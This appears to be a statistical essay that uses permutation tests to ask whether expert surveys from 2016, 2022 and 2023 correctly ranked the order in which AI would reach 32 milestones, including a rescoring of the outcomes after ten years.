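Of all shuffles, 2.8% beat the experts' score and 8.7% match it, so ties account for most of the exact p-value of 0.115. Approximating the distribution of scores with a normal curve ignores the ties and gives a p-value of 0.055, about half the exact figure. With ten achievements, no possible score has a p-value between 0.028 and 0.115, so testing the rounded forecasts at a 5% threshold is the same as testing them at 2.8%.

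Some methods make the p-value less cautious by breaking ties at random. Fischer and Ramdas attach a random number to each score, and Cha and colleagues recommend a similar adjustment for testers who don't mind the extra randomness. For the experts, the adjusted p-value could fall anywhere between 0.028 and 0.115. Hemerik and Goeman warn that such results are harder to reproduce. For a short list, it seems better to report the cautious p-value with the share of ties, so readers can see how much the ties matter.

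Converting the experts' dates more finely, by straight-line interpolation, is a better way to reduce ties, and it gives much the same answer as rounding. The experts score 0.216 and the average shuffle scores 0.268. That lead is about 1.35 standard deviations, smaller than the 1.6 for rounded forecasts, but the p-value is slightly lower because few shuffles match the experts' score exactly. The p-value is about 0.09, estimated from a bell curve corrected for lopsidedness.

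### How much depends on a few judgments

Levermore's outcome judgments affect the result more than the conversion does. The table gives the exact p-value for rounded forecasts under several sets of judgments. The strict set counts all the disputed milestones as failures, and the lenient set counts them all as achievements.

| Outcome judgments | Achieved | Experts' score | Average shuffle | p-value |
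|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levermore's final judgments | 10 | 0.213 | 0.267 | 0.115 |
| His first judgments: StarCraft achieved, explaining moves not | 10 | 0.188 | 0.267 | 0.028 |
| Final, with StarCraft also achieved | 11 | 0.213 | 0.285 | 0.046 |
| Final, with the school essay also achieved | 11 | 0.238 | 0.285 | 0.16 |
| Final, but sorting long lists not achieved | 9 | 0.213 | 0.249 | 0.23 |
| Final, but poker not achieved | 9 | 0.238 | 0.249 | 0.48 |
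| Strict set | 5 | 0.163 | 0.177 | 0.42 |
| Lenient set | 14 | 0.288 | 0.339 | 0.15 |

Levermore changed two judgments within days of publication, which moved the p-value from 0.028 to 0.115. The result was statistically significant with the original judgments but not with the final ones.

Counting StarCraft as an achievement changes the p-value but not the Brier score. Its forecast was 50%, which gives a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so the experts' score stays at 0.213. But most of the forecasts are 10%, so an extra achievement worsens the average score of the shuffled forecasts. The experts' lead over that average grows, and the p-value drops to 0.046. Angry Birds also has a 50% forecast, so it would have the same effect if a lab had tried the game and won. Counting the sorting milestone as a failure raises the p-value to 0.23, again without changing the score.

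The poker milestone affects the result most because it is the only one with a 90% forecast. If it counts as a failure, nearly half of all shuffles score at least as well as the experts' actual forecasts.

Most of these p-values are above 0.05, and the only two below it require counting StarCraft as achieved. A tester who chose the judgments after seeing the table could report almost any result, from fairly strong evidence to none.

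### What the result supports

The result is weak evidence that the experts' ordering carried some information. The experts scored better than the average shuffle under every set of judgments in the table, and better than 88% of shuffles on Levermore's final judgments. But a p-value of 0.115 is too high to rule out luck, even before allowing for milestones that tend to succeed or fail together.

The result is also far from showing that the experts knew nothing about the order. The correlation between their rounded forecasts and the outcomes was 0.29. If that is the true strength of their knowledge, a test with 32 milestones would reach the 5% threshold only about half the time, by a standard approximation that ignores ties. An 80% chance of reaching it would require about 75 milestones of the same kind.

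Levermore expected to have about twice as much data within another five years. More of the experts' dates will have passed by then, but a test at a single cut-off date will still have only 32 milestones. Pairing each achieved milestone with each unachieved one gave 220 pairs in 2023, and the maximum, from an even split of 16 and 16, is 256. New lists of milestones would therefore help more than waiting.

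Mason recommends confidence intervals over p-values for measuring how large the lead might be. One way to get them is the *bootstrap*, which draws events at random with replacement but keeps each forecast with its own outcome. It shows how much the score might vary across new events if the forecasts are as good as they seem. For the Brisbane rainfall forecasts, which had a correlation of 0.35, Mason's 95% interval ran from −0.13 to 0.63.

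For the 2016 milestones, the usual large-sample formula gives the experts' lead a standard error of 0.040. The 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.13, so the true lead could be zero, or it could be more than twice the observed 0.055. Even this range is rough, because the lead depends heavily on poker and falls to 0.025 without it. A bootstrap sample leaves out any given milestone 36% of the time.

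Levermore shuffled individual milestones across the whole list, so his conclusion about *areas* of AI needs separate evidence. A simple comparison points the other way. The experts expected games and robotics to move faster than the rest, but by Levermore's count they moved more slowly. The experts' rounded forecasts average 34% for the seven milestones that involve playing games and the three that involve robots, compared with 15% for the other 22. AI had achieved only one of those ten, against nine of the other 22.

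The experts' lead came from the order within those groups. Poker had the highest forecast of the ten game and robot milestones and was the only one that AI achieved. Among the other 22, the experts gave 50% to three (grouping images, sorting lists and answering factoid questions), and AI achieved all three. This suggests the experts were better at judging which tasks within a field were easier than at judging which fields would move fastest. But anyone can find a pattern like this by dividing up a short list after seeing the outcomes, so this one needs testing on new milestones.

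## When a shuffle gives the wrong answer

Randomly reassigned forecasts do at least as well as the 2016 experts about one time in nine. That figure is right only if the milestones were interchangeable to someone who knew nothing about AI, but some were plainly harder than others, and some were likely to happen together. The way a tester handles the experts' answers can also make the result misleading. The figures below for the 2016 milestones are new calculations from the survey's published medians and Levermore's outcome judgments, using his rounded forecasts unless otherwise noted.

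### Events that anyone could tell apart

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where nobody can predict the weather beyond knowing each island's climate. Suppose it rains on eight days out of ten on one island and on two out of ten on the other. Every day, a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain for the wet island and 20% for the dry one.

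Over ten days on each island, these forecasts have a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the base-rate forecast and 0.34 for the average shuffle. Their ranking score is 0.80, and only 1.2% of shuffles do as well. The whole advantage comes from knowing which island is wetter. The forecaster has no idea which days will be wet on either island, even though these results look like strong evidence of skill.

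Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days of temperatures on each island. The forecasts were random draws from each island's climate, yet they appeared more skilful on the usual scores the further apart the two climates were set. Hamill and Juras found a similar problem in real forecasts of winter rain across the United States. A common skill score, which gives 0 to random forecasts and 1 to perfect ones, was about 0.415 when they pooled all locations. It fell to about 0.28 when they sorted the locations into six groups by rainfall, scored each group separately and averaged the results.

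The 2016 list also includes four milestones that a layperson could have guessed would take longer than answering factoid questions: translating a newly discovered language, writing a bestseller, proving publishable theorems and winning the Putnam competition. The experts expected each to take at least ten years to reach even a 10% chance of happening, and none had happened by 2023. Removing these four raises the p-value from 0.115 to 0.18 and lowers the ranking score from 0.62 to 0.60. Part of the rise in the p-value comes from having a shorter list.

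The usual solution is to shuffle only within groups of comparable events, so a forecast for the wet island can only move to another day on that island. All forecasts for an island are the same, so every shuffle scores 0.16 and the false lead disappears. The groups can differ in size. *Exchangeability blocks*, a help page for the permutation-testing program PALM, gives an example with groups of four and three. Shuffling within those groups allows 144 arrangements instead of 5,040.

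Hamill and Juras also suggest changing the event so that it is equally likely everywhere, such as a temperature above each island's own median. For AI milestones, a tester could ask non-experts for the date by which each one has an even chance of happening, and then test whether experts could predict which ones would happen before those dates. Whatever the method, Hamill and Juras advise checking that forecasts with no skill score zero. A tester can do this by running laypeople's forecasts through the same procedure. If the laypeople's forecasts also beat the shuffle, beating it isn't evidence of expertise.

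### Events that happen together

A shuffle requires events to be exchangeable, a weaker condition than independence. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (2014) that observations can depend on one another and still be exchangeable, as long as they are all equally dependent. A faster pace of AI research therefore doesn't invalidate the shuffle if it makes every milestone more likely by the same amount. The shuffle can give the wrong answer when some milestones are more closely linked than others, as when Levermore credited five of his ten achievements to ChatGPT.

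Suppose eight milestones form four pairs, a single system always achieves both milestones in a pair, and an expert gives high forecasts to the two pairs that happen. An ordinary shuffle moves the eight forecasts individually, so the chance of picking the right four milestones by luck comes out as one in 70. But because the milestones in each pair happen together, the expert only had to pick two pairs out of four, which has a one in six chance.

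Real groups are rarely so tightly linked. For N events in groups of k, a standard approximation is:

effective number of events = N / (1 + (k − 1) × r × s)

Here r is the correlation between forecasts in the same group, and s is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. If r and s are both 0.5, 32 events in eight groups of four carry about as much information as 18 independent events. A shuffle that ignores the groups would then give a p-value of 0.05 when the correct value is about 0.11.

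Because the formula multiplies the two correlations, the error disappears if either one is zero. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, found the same pattern in simulations. With free shuffling, the rate of false alarms was correct when only one of the two variables was dependent within families, and too high when both were. They then looked for links between body size and the shape of the brain's surface in about 500 people, many of them siblings. With free shuffling, four small regions showed apparently significant links. When they allowed only shuffles that preserved the family structure, none of the four links was significant.

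Shuffling whole groups keeps linked events together. In the example with four pairs, the tester moves each pair of forecasts as a unit, which gives the correct probability of one in six. Winkler and colleagues allow two groups to trade places only if they have the same size and internal structure. For a series of forecasts over time, Mason describes a similar method that shuffles runs of consecutive dates. However, Winkler and colleagues found that when the data were independent, restricted shuffles were slightly but consistently worse at detecting real effects than unrestricted ones.

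### Ranking fields and ranking tasks within a field

Grouping the events by field also makes it possible to test separately whether experts know which fields of AI will advance fastest and whether they know which tasks within a field are easiest. A free shuffle tests both together. The table divides the 2016 milestones into eight fields, mostly following the order in which AI Impacts listed the tasks.

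| Field | Milestones | Average forecast | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and phone banking | 4 | 10% | 0 |
| Vision and speech | 5 | 18% | 3 |
| Mathematics and physics | 3 | 10% | 0 |
| Playing games | 7 | 39% | 1 |
| Robots | 3 | 23% | 0 |
| Programming | 2 | 30% | 2 |
| Answering questions and explaining moves | 4 | 20% | 4 |
| Writing and music | 4 | 10% | 0 |

Outcomes within a field were strongly correlated (about 0.64), but forecasts within a field were only weakly correlated (about 0.07). By the formula above, the list is equivalent to about 28 independent events, so grouping by field makes the p-value of 0.115 only slightly less reliable. This estimate doesn't account for dependence between fields, which can arise because one system can achieve milestones in several of them.

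The ideal test of whether the experts ranked the fields correctly would shuffle whole fields, but the fields differ in size. A rough alternative is to calculate each field's average forecast and the share of its milestones that AI achieved, then shuffle the eight averages among the fields. Before shuffling, the correlation between the averages and the shares is 0.35, and 19% of shuffles produce one at least as high. With only eight fields, the correlation would have to be above roughly 0.6 to reach the 5% threshold.

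To test whether the experts ranked tasks correctly within a field, the tester shuffles forecasts only inside each field. Six of the eight fields can't affect the result, because AI achieved either all of their milestones or none. In vision and speech, the experts gave their single 50% forecast to an achieved milestone, and a shuffle has a three-in-five chance of doing the same. In games, a shuffle has a one-in-seven chance of assigning the 90% forecast to poker. No arrangement within the fields scores better than the experts' own, and the chance of matching it is 3/5 × 1/7, or 0.086.

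The experts' lead within groups is how much worse the score gets, on average, when the tester shuffles forecasts only inside each group. The rest of their 0.055 lead over the free shuffle is their lead between groups. The previous section's simpler division, which separated games and robots from everything else, gives a very different split.

| Division | Lead within groups | Lead between groups | p-value within groups |
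|---|---|---|---|
| Games and robots against the rest | 0.079 | −0.025 | 0.005 |
| Eight fields | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.086 |

The two-way division makes the experts look excellent at ranking tasks and bad at ranking fields. With eight fields, they look moderately good at ranking tasks and slightly better than chance at ranking fields, so we can't tell from these data whether experts are good at ranking fields. The p-value of 0.005 for the two-way division is untrustworthy because the division follows a pattern that Levermore noticed after judging the outcomes. Someone who hasn't seen the outcomes should define the groups.

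### Too few events

A short list can miss real knowledge. To estimate how many events a test needs, it helps to convert the correlation r between forecasts and outcomes with Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). Across lists of N independent events, z varies with a standard deviation of about 1/√(N − 3). To pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, z must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero. To pass it four times in five, the true value must lie another 0.842 standard deviations above that. Therefore:

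N = 3 + ((1.645 + 0.842) / z)²

The 2016 correlation is 0.287 before rounding to 0.29, which gives z = 0.295. Dividing 2.487 by 0.295 gives 8.43. Squaring that gives 71, and adding 3 gives the 74 events the test needs. For a correlation of 0.15, z is 0.151 and the test needs about 275 events.

| True correlation | Events needed to detect it four times in five | Chance of detecting it with 32 events |
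|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 274 | 20% |
| 0.29 | 74 | 48% |
| 0.43 | about 32 | 80% |
| 0.50 | 24 | 90% |

These figures are for independent events and ignore ties. If the events came in groups of four with both correlations at 0.5, as in the earlier example, the 74 would become about 130.

When a short list of events passes the test, the measured correlation also tends to be too high. With 32 events, only a correlation of about 0.30 or more reaches the 5% threshold. If the true correlation is 0.15, every list that passes overstates it by a factor of two or more. After a strong result from a short list, a repeat test will probably give a weaker one, even if the experts do know something.

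The base rate also limits how small the p-value can be. If only one of 20 events has happened, the smallest possible p-value is one in 20, even for an expert who gave that event the highest forecast. Researchers can add events, combine several lists while shuffling each one separately, or report a range for the lead instead of a verdict on whether the forecasts carry information.

### Ties and coarse answers

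Ties weaken a test because experts get no credit for distinctions that their recorded answers don't show. Fifteen of the 2016 milestones are tied at a median 50% date of 10 years. They include 54 pairs of one achieved and one unachieved milestone, and the medians don't show which milestone in each pair was expected first.

The experts may still have had a view about which milestone in each of these pairs would come first. The achieved milestone comes first in 69% of the pairs, counting ties as half, if we order them by the 50% dates that Grace and colleagues fitted to individual answers. This is some evidence, but not strong evidence, because random ordering would do as well about one time in nine. The extra information may also come from people who were asked the fixed-years question, whose answers are not in Levermore's medians.

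Raw individual answers can therefore help break ties. In a new survey, it would be better to ask respondents to put the events in order as well as date them, because someone who writes "10 years" for two tasks may have a clear opinion about which will come first.

### The group's order and each person's order

A panel can rank events well even if its members barely can, because averaging cancels out individual errors. Suppose each person's forecasts have a correlation of 0.10 with the outcomes and with every other person's forecasts. The average forecast of 16 such people has a correlation of 0.10/√(0.10 + 0.90/16), or about 0.25, with the outcomes. A test of the average forecast therefore measures what the panel knew together, not how much to trust one researcher.

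Group medians can also differ for reasons unrelated to the milestones. Each researcher in the 2016 survey saw only four milestones, so some milestones will have drawn more optimists than others. Researchers' forecasts varied widely. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia collectively gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. The gap was much smaller for some nearer-term milestones, such as truck driving.

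A tester with the individual answers can remove these differences in level by comparing each person's forecasts only with that person's other forecasts. The obvious way is to shuffle each respondent's four answers among the four milestones they saw, then add up the scores across respondents. About 21% of respondents would contribute nothing, because AI had achieved none or all of their milestones.

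Shuffling each person's forecasts separately can make one lucky guess look like strong evidence. Suppose 300 people have read the same article and all say that A will come before B. If A does come first, separate shuffles count this as 300 independent correct guesses, and the p-value is practically zero, even though the article had an even chance of being right by luck. The result only rules out the already implausible idea that the 300 people answered independently at random.

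To test whether people knew which events would come first, the tester should instead shuffle the outcomes among the milestones, use the same shuffled outcomes for every respondent, and rescore everyone. This preserves the agreement between respondents and correctly treats the 2016 survey as having 32 events. More respondents make the panel's forecasts more precise, but they don't add events to test those forecasts against.

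### One cut-off date

A test at one date shows how well the experts ranked the events that had happened by then against all the others. An early test mostly checks whether they identified the first few events to happen, and a late test mostly checks whether they identified the last few, so the same experts can do well on one and badly on the other.

With a short list, the next few events can also change the result. Suppose two more of the 2016 milestones happen and the tester still uses the original 5.5-year forecasts. The p-value rises from 0.115 to 0.22 if the two are the school essay and translation, both forecast at 10%, and falls to 0.014 if they are StarCraft and Angry Birds, both forecast at 50%.

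It helps to choose several cut-offs in advance and report the results for all of them. But the tests at different cut-offs are not independent. A milestone AI achieved in 2023 still counts as achieved in 2028, so a lucky early result carries over into later ones.

A new test can leave out the milestones that had already happened. For the 2016 survey, a tester would take the 22 milestones that Levermore judged unachieved in 2023, wait for some of them to happen, and shuffle the forecasts only among those 22. This checks whether the experts knew what would come next, without crediting them again for milestones already achieved, such as poker. The experts would start at a disadvantage, because their 50% forecasts for four of the 22 have already missed the first date.

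### Choosing the best of many results

Levermore left out the fixed-years question, but a tester can rank milestones by their 10-year probabilities without waiting for the 10 years to pass. This ranking orders 157.5 of the 220 pairs correctly, counting each tie as half, which gives a ranking score of 0.72 and a p-value of about 0.03. Ranking by the 50% dates from the other question gives a score of 0.61 and a p-value of about 0.16.

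So the same survey and the same outcome judgments can give a significant result or an unremarkable one, depending on the version of the question. The better result may reflect real knowledge and is worth testing on new outcomes, but someone who tried both versions and reported only the better one would overstate the evidence. A simple correction is to multiply the smaller p-value by the number of attempts. This gives about 0.05 here, but it accounts only for the choice between two questions. Testers can also choose among conversions, measures, cut-offs and outcome judgments. With ten independent attempts, uninformed forecasts would reach the 5% threshold at least once 40% of the time.

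Thresholds deserve particular suspicion. In *Using the SAL technique for spatial verification of cloud processes*, Weniger and Friederichs (2016) compared forecast cloud patterns with satellite images, using a threshold to decide what counted as a cloud. They found that changing settings such as the threshold could affect some scores more than completely breaking the match in time between forecasts and images. The result of a shuffle test based on such scores could therefore depend more on the settings than on the forecasts.

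Multiplying p-values is too harsh when the attempts are closely related, as most are here. A better method is to repeat the whole search on every shuffle:

1. Calculate the lead on every measure, conversion and cut-off in the search, in standard deviations so that they are comparable, and record the largest.
2. Shuffle the events once, using the same shuffle for every version of the forecasts, and again record the largest lead.
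3. Repeat step 2 many times, and count how often the largest shuffled lead is at least as big as the largest real one.

The resulting p-value allows for the search because the tester searched every shuffle for a favorable combination in the same way. This works only if the search includes everything the tester tried, even attempts they dropped early. Different judgments about outcomes are harder to include because they change the events themselves, so the tester should settle those first.

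### A checklist for someone else's test

- Look for a comparison with non-experts or a simple rule. If the list mixes easy and very hard events, a lead over the free shuffle may reflect common knowledge.
- Look for events that one cause could bring about together. If there are several, the test should shuffle them as a group, or at least show how the result changes when they count as one event.
- Find out who defined any groups, and whether they had seen the outcomes.
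- Count the events that happened as well as the events on the list, and work out how strong a correlation the test could detect. A list of 32 usually misses a correlation of 0.15.
- Check how many shuffles tie with the real score, and whether the p-value counts them.
- Check whether the forecasts are individual answers or group medians. If a p-value is tiny because hundreds of people answered, check that every respondent got the same shuffled outcomes.
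- Change the one or two most doubtful outcome judgments and see whether the conclusion survives.
- Ask what the result was at other cut-off dates.
- Look for a plan with a date on it. Without one, count the measures, conversions and question versions that the tester could have used, and treat a p-value just below 0.05 as weak evidence.

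## How experts' ordering of AI milestones has held up

AI researchers answered questions about the same 32 milestones again in 2022 and 2023, which makes it possible to test whether a new panel ordered them any better. The ten-year forecasts from 2016 came due in mid-2026, allowing a second shuffle of the original forecasts. The ranking scores, ten-year scores and p-values below are new calculations.

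### The 2022 survey

The 2022 survey used the same wording as in 2016, and 738 researchers took part, nearly all of them new. In Asterisk, Scott Alexander compared both surveys with events up to early 2023. By his count, the 2016 panel's median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. For the 2022 panel, nine milestones came earlier than the median date, and none came on time or late. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening by then.

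The finding that no milestones were late means little, because none could have been late yet. Alexander published in June 2023, and the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, for Angry Birds. The eight surprises are much stronger evidence that the panel's dates were too late.

Three of the nine milestones had already happened when the survey went out. By Alexander's dates, AI mastered poker in 2019 and could group unfamiliar images and write simple Python code by 2021. The experts expected poker in 2027 and the other two in 2025. Perhaps some respondents assumed that a survey about the future wouldn't ask about the past, and thought they had misunderstood the question. Alexander tests this explanation with five milestones that, according to his judges, ChatGPT met about three months after the survey closed. The explanation doesn't apply to these, since they were still in the future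 when the experts answered, and the experts had put them four to ten years away.

These failures concern the level of the forecasts. For the ordering, Alexander reports a "truly abysmal" correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks that experts expected soonest and the tasks that AI solved first. Randomly shuffling forecasts among 32 events gives correlations with a standard deviation of 1/√31, or about 0.18. Luck alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.1 about 29% of the time, and at least 0.2 about 13% of the time. His figure therefore does not clearly distinguish modest knowledge from none. A panel whose true correlation was 0.29, the 2016 experts' figure, would still score below 0.2 about 30% of the time.

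The ranking score gives a kinder picture. Using Alexander's median dates and his nine achievements, the 2022 panel scores 0.67, and about 6% of shuffles would do as well. The 2016 medians score 0.69 on the same nine achievements. So the 2022 panel was far worse than its predecessor at saying when things would happen, but about equally good at saying which would happen first. (Alexander's two tables disagree about transcription and about making a video from a new angle. Counting both as achieved leaves the 2022 score at 0.67.)

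Part of that score comes from ranking three milestones that AI had already reached. Without them, the 2022 panel's ranking score falls to 0.59 and the 2016 panel's to 0.64. Five of the six remaining achievements came from a single system, so the six are weaker evidence than six separate events would be.

### Naming the same distance every year

Alexander suspects that many experts named a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of forecasting a date. He cites Platt's Law, the observation that people always put transformative AI about 30 years away. If experts take "hard, but not impossible" to mean six years away, they will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If the event then happens in 2023, the first panel will seem much more skilled than the second, although both used the same rule.

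To check this, he calculated how far each median date moved between the two surveys, which were six years apart. The dates would not move if the panel stuck to them, and would move six years if it always placed each milestone the same number of years away. The median movement was three years.

The individual milestones shifted less uniformly than that suggests. The forecast dates for five of them, including running a 5 km race and sorting long lists, moved exactly six years later. Eight moved only one year later, mostly because a median of "10 years" in 2016 became "5 years" in 2022. Three moved much earlier: publishable theorems by 29 years, the Putnam competition by 24 and a bestselling novel by 14. Experts giving the same number of years in both surveys therefore explains some of the answers, but they changed their minds about others.

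Surveys about human-level AI also give the theory only partial support. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report that researchers surveyed in late 2019 gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, only two years later than in the 2016 data, though just over three years had passed. But among the 49 people matched across both surveys, the date slipped 14 years, from 2062 to 2076, when a fixed distance would have moved it by only about three. The group was too small for this change to be statistically significant.

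A forecaster who always says "three years" for easy tasks and "ten years" for harder ones will get every date wrong when progress speeds up, but may still rank the tasks correctly. This habit would explain why the 2022 panel's dates were so much less accurate than the 2016 panel's while their ranking scores were so similar.

Alexander also answers the view that one might as well replace such forecasts with the words "we don't know". He gives three reasons for keeping them:

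- The forecasts have carried more than zero information, and here he cites the correlation of 0.1 to 0.2.
- Zero information is a very low bar. Anyone who thinks that AI able to beat humans at everything is likelier to arrive 20 years from now than 20 seconds from now, or 20 millennia from now, is already making a forecast.
- People use "we don't know" as an excuse to cheat. They slide from "it isn't definitely soon" to "it must be late", or the other way round.

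His evidence for the first reason is weak, since uninformed forecasts would often show a correlation that high. The second reason is right, but it supports only a rough sense of the level and gives no reason to trust the order. The third seems the most useful in practice, because a reader who rejects the experts' dates still has to act on some date and will probably have thought about it less than the experts did.

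### The 2023 survey

Grace and colleagues ran the survey again in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, with 2,778 respondents. Forecasts for 21 of the 32 milestones were earlier than in 2022 and 11 were later, with an average shift of one year earlier. But of 18 tasks compared with the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the new surveys and three had earlier ones, despite the rapid progress in between.

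Most of the changes in forecasts from 2022 to 2023 were small compared with the disagreement among respondents. Grace and colleagues tested each milestone separately, using answers to the fixed-probabilities question. Seven of the 32 changes had a p-value below 0.05, where chance alone would produce one or two, and all seven forecasts moved earlier. The clearest change was for bestselling fiction, where the typical predicted wait fell by about six years, while the wait for publishable theorems hardly changed.

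The five tasks that researchers expected soonest in 2023 were simple Python code, a good history essay, Angry Birds, factoid questions and poker. By Alexander's count, AI had already done all of them except Angry Birds, which it had not done by either earlier survey. Respondents seem to have noticed that the other four were within reach, which improved their ordering, but not that AI had finished them. The 2022 order showed the same mixture of learning and inattention.

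### The 2016 milestones after ten years

The first survey closed on 28 June 2016, so its ten-year forecasts reached their deadline at the end of June 2026. Levermore wrote in 2023 that he would probably update his scoring a year later, but nobody appears to have published a ten-year rescoring.

With his rounding, the median forecasts at ten years put nine milestones at 90%, 19 at 50% and four at 10%. Since a 50% forecast scores the same whatever happens, only the other 13 milestones affect the experts' score. An achievement lowers the sum by 0.8 if its forecast was 90% and raises it by 0.8 if its forecast was 10%. Therefore:

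experts' score = 0.3775 − 0.025 × (achieved at 90% − achieved at 10%)

average shuffle = 0.3775 − 0.125 × (share of all 32 achieved)

The 19 milestones with a 50% forecast still affect the second formula, because a shuffle can give any of them a forecast of 90% or 10%. Each one that counts as achieved lowers the average result across shuffles by about 0.004.

The outcomes can be read in three ways. The *strict* reading counts only public results that clearly match the survey's wording. The *public* reading also counts only public results, but interprets the wording generously. The *lenient* reading adds near misses and tasks that a leading lab could probably do within a year if it tried, which is close to the survey's definition of "feasible". Levermore allowed a year for feasible abilities to appear in public, so by his rule the final count should wait until mid-2027. The readings below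 use evidence up to December 2026.

#### The nine milestones at 90%

Grouping images of unseen objects and answering factoid questions count as achieved under every reading. Poker does too, though this is less certain. All three of Alexander's judges accepted the 2019 program Pluribus, and seven years later a leading lab could probably build a program that wins the World Series of Poker, including in other forms of the game.

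The milestone for sorting long lists counts as met under the public and lenient readings but not under the strict one, because Levermore's evidence didn't show a system learning to sort.

AlphaStar trailed the very best StarCraft II players in 2019, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still presents AlphaStar as the landmark result.

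The more recent *JEV-Star* (2026) describes a cheap way to control StarCraft II units, in some cases with GPT-6 doing the planning, and reports ten wins in small battle scenarios. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave language models one hour each to write a program that plays the older game, StarCraft: Brood War. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs that won 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written programs. Neither project tests what a leading lab could do with a year of work, so the milestone counts as met only on the lenient reading.

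The remaining four are harder to judge, and for lack of clear evidence to overturn it, the strict and public readings keep Levermore's 2023 verdict that AI had not achieved them:

- *Angry Birds*: playing new levels better than the best human players. The obstacle is probably lack of interest. Claude models finished two full Pokémon games in May and June 2026 with no special training for them, according to Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), so a lab that wanted to master a simple catapult game would have a good chance. The lenient reading counts it.
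- *Atari after 20 minutes*: beating human novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. Similar reasoning applies, with less confidence because the practice limit is so tight. The lenient reading counts it.
- *Telephone banking*: serving customers as well as human operators do, including on one-off requests, "without annoying customers more than humans". Current models can probably handle the conversations, so the lenient reading counts it. Lack of interest is no excuse here, though, since banks would gain a lot from a system that met this standard.
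- *Laundry*: folding as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. Robots must match people for speed as well as neatness, and it fails on all three readings.

#### The four milestones at 10%

The Putnam competition gives undergraduates very hard problems with known solutions. According to Planned Obsolescence, several AI systems got a perfect score at the July 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. That is a different contest, but AI systems were also settling questions that professional mathematicians had left open. Matching the best Putnam entrants is clearly feasible, so the milestone counts as met under every interpretation.

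The theorem milestone is to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". By mid-August 2026, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had verified them. These results show that AI can handle mathematics of the required difficulty, but not that it meets the milestone's other requirements. People had posed those questions, and Planned Obsolescence reports that, according to some critics, AI agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the papers alone. The milestone doesn't mention writing papers, but it does require the AI to come up with the theorems. The milestone is unmet on the strict reading and met on the other two.

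The last two milestones fail on all three readings. One is to translate a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts, using a single document written in both languages. No public test seems to meet this description. The other is to write a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list. Zhang and colleagues found that experts' 50% date for this moved from 2059 in the 2016 data to 2034 in the 2019 survey. But in August 2026, Planned Obsolescence still described AI agents' writing as poor.

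#### The scores

For the share of all 32 milestones, only four of the 19 at 50% count under the strict reading: the school essay, making a video from a new angle, and the two about open-ended and unsettled questions. Under the public and lenient readings, 13 count: those four plus translation, transcription, reading aloud, Python code, explaining game moves, recognizing an object seen once, all Atari games, and the two about composing songs. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, supports one of the song milestones, since it marks its own forecast that an AI-generated song would break into the top charts as correct. Thirteen is a rough count, but an error of two or three would change the average across shuffles by only about 0.01.

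| Reading | Achieved at 90% | Achieved at 10% | Achieved of all 32 | Experts' score | Average shuffle | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 of 9 | 1 of 4 | 8 | 0.328 | 0.346 | 0.44 |
| Public | 4 of 9 | 2 of 4 | 19 | 0.328 | 0.303 | 0.80 |
| Lenient | 8 of 9 | 2 of 4 | 23 | 0.228 | 0.288 | 0.12 |

On the public reading, the experts' forecasts scored slightly worse than a typical random shuffle of the same forecasts among the milestones. They also scored worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. Their total was nearly right, however, since the 32 forecasts add up to 18 expected achievements and 19 happened. Grace and colleagues had likewise reported in 2017 that researchers expected 20 of the 32 within ten years. Checking only the total would therefore overstate how well these experts understood AI progress.

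Under the lenient reading, the experts again have a lead, of 0.060, which is about the same size as in 2023 and about as likely to be luck. This lead depends on counting as achieved several tasks that nobody has shown AI doing. If laundry counted too, the p-value would fall from 0.12 to 0.03, and if telephone banking didn't count, it would rise to 0.26. The survey asked only about feasibility, which is a good argument for leniency. But most of the tasks that need this argument have forecasts of 90%, so accepting it helps the experts far more than it hurts them.

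Ten years is also an awkward cut-off because so many respondents gave it as their answer. If the cut-off were just under ten years, 21 of the 32 rounded forecasts would be lower: fifteen would fall from 50% to 10%, and six from 90% to 50%. This changes the scores considerably but not the pattern. The experts still score better than the average shuffle by 0.050 on the strict reading and 0.063 on the lenient one, and worse by 0.013 on the public one.

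Testing only the 22 milestones that Levermore judged unachieved in 2023 avoids counting old successes again. On the public reading, nine of those 22 have happened since, and ranking them by the experts' 50% dates gives a ranking score of 0.36. Guessing would be expected to score 0.5, so a milestone the experts expected later was more likely to have come first. About one in eight random reassignments of the dates would score as low, so this is weak evidence that the experts' order was backwards. On the lenient reading, 13 of the 22 have happened and the score is 0.66. The result depends almost entirely on whether four unproven tasks (StarCraft, Angry Birds, Atari after 20 minutes and telephone banking) count as feasible.

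### Mathematics before laundry

The experts' largest ordering error was in mathematics. In 2016, their median 50% date was 50 years away for publishable theorems and 35 years away for the Putnam competition, the two longest waits on the list. The dates for Angry Birds, StarCraft and laundry were 4, 5 and 5.5 years away. A decade later, AI systems were solving open problems in mathematics, but nobody had clearly shown one beating the best Angry Birds players or folding shirts as fast as a shop assistant.

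Later panels corrected only part of this. By 2022 the median date for the Putnam competition was 2027, the same as for laundry, and this large change was justified. The median date for publishable theorems had moved 29 years earlier, but it was still the last of the 32 milestones in both 2022 and 2023.

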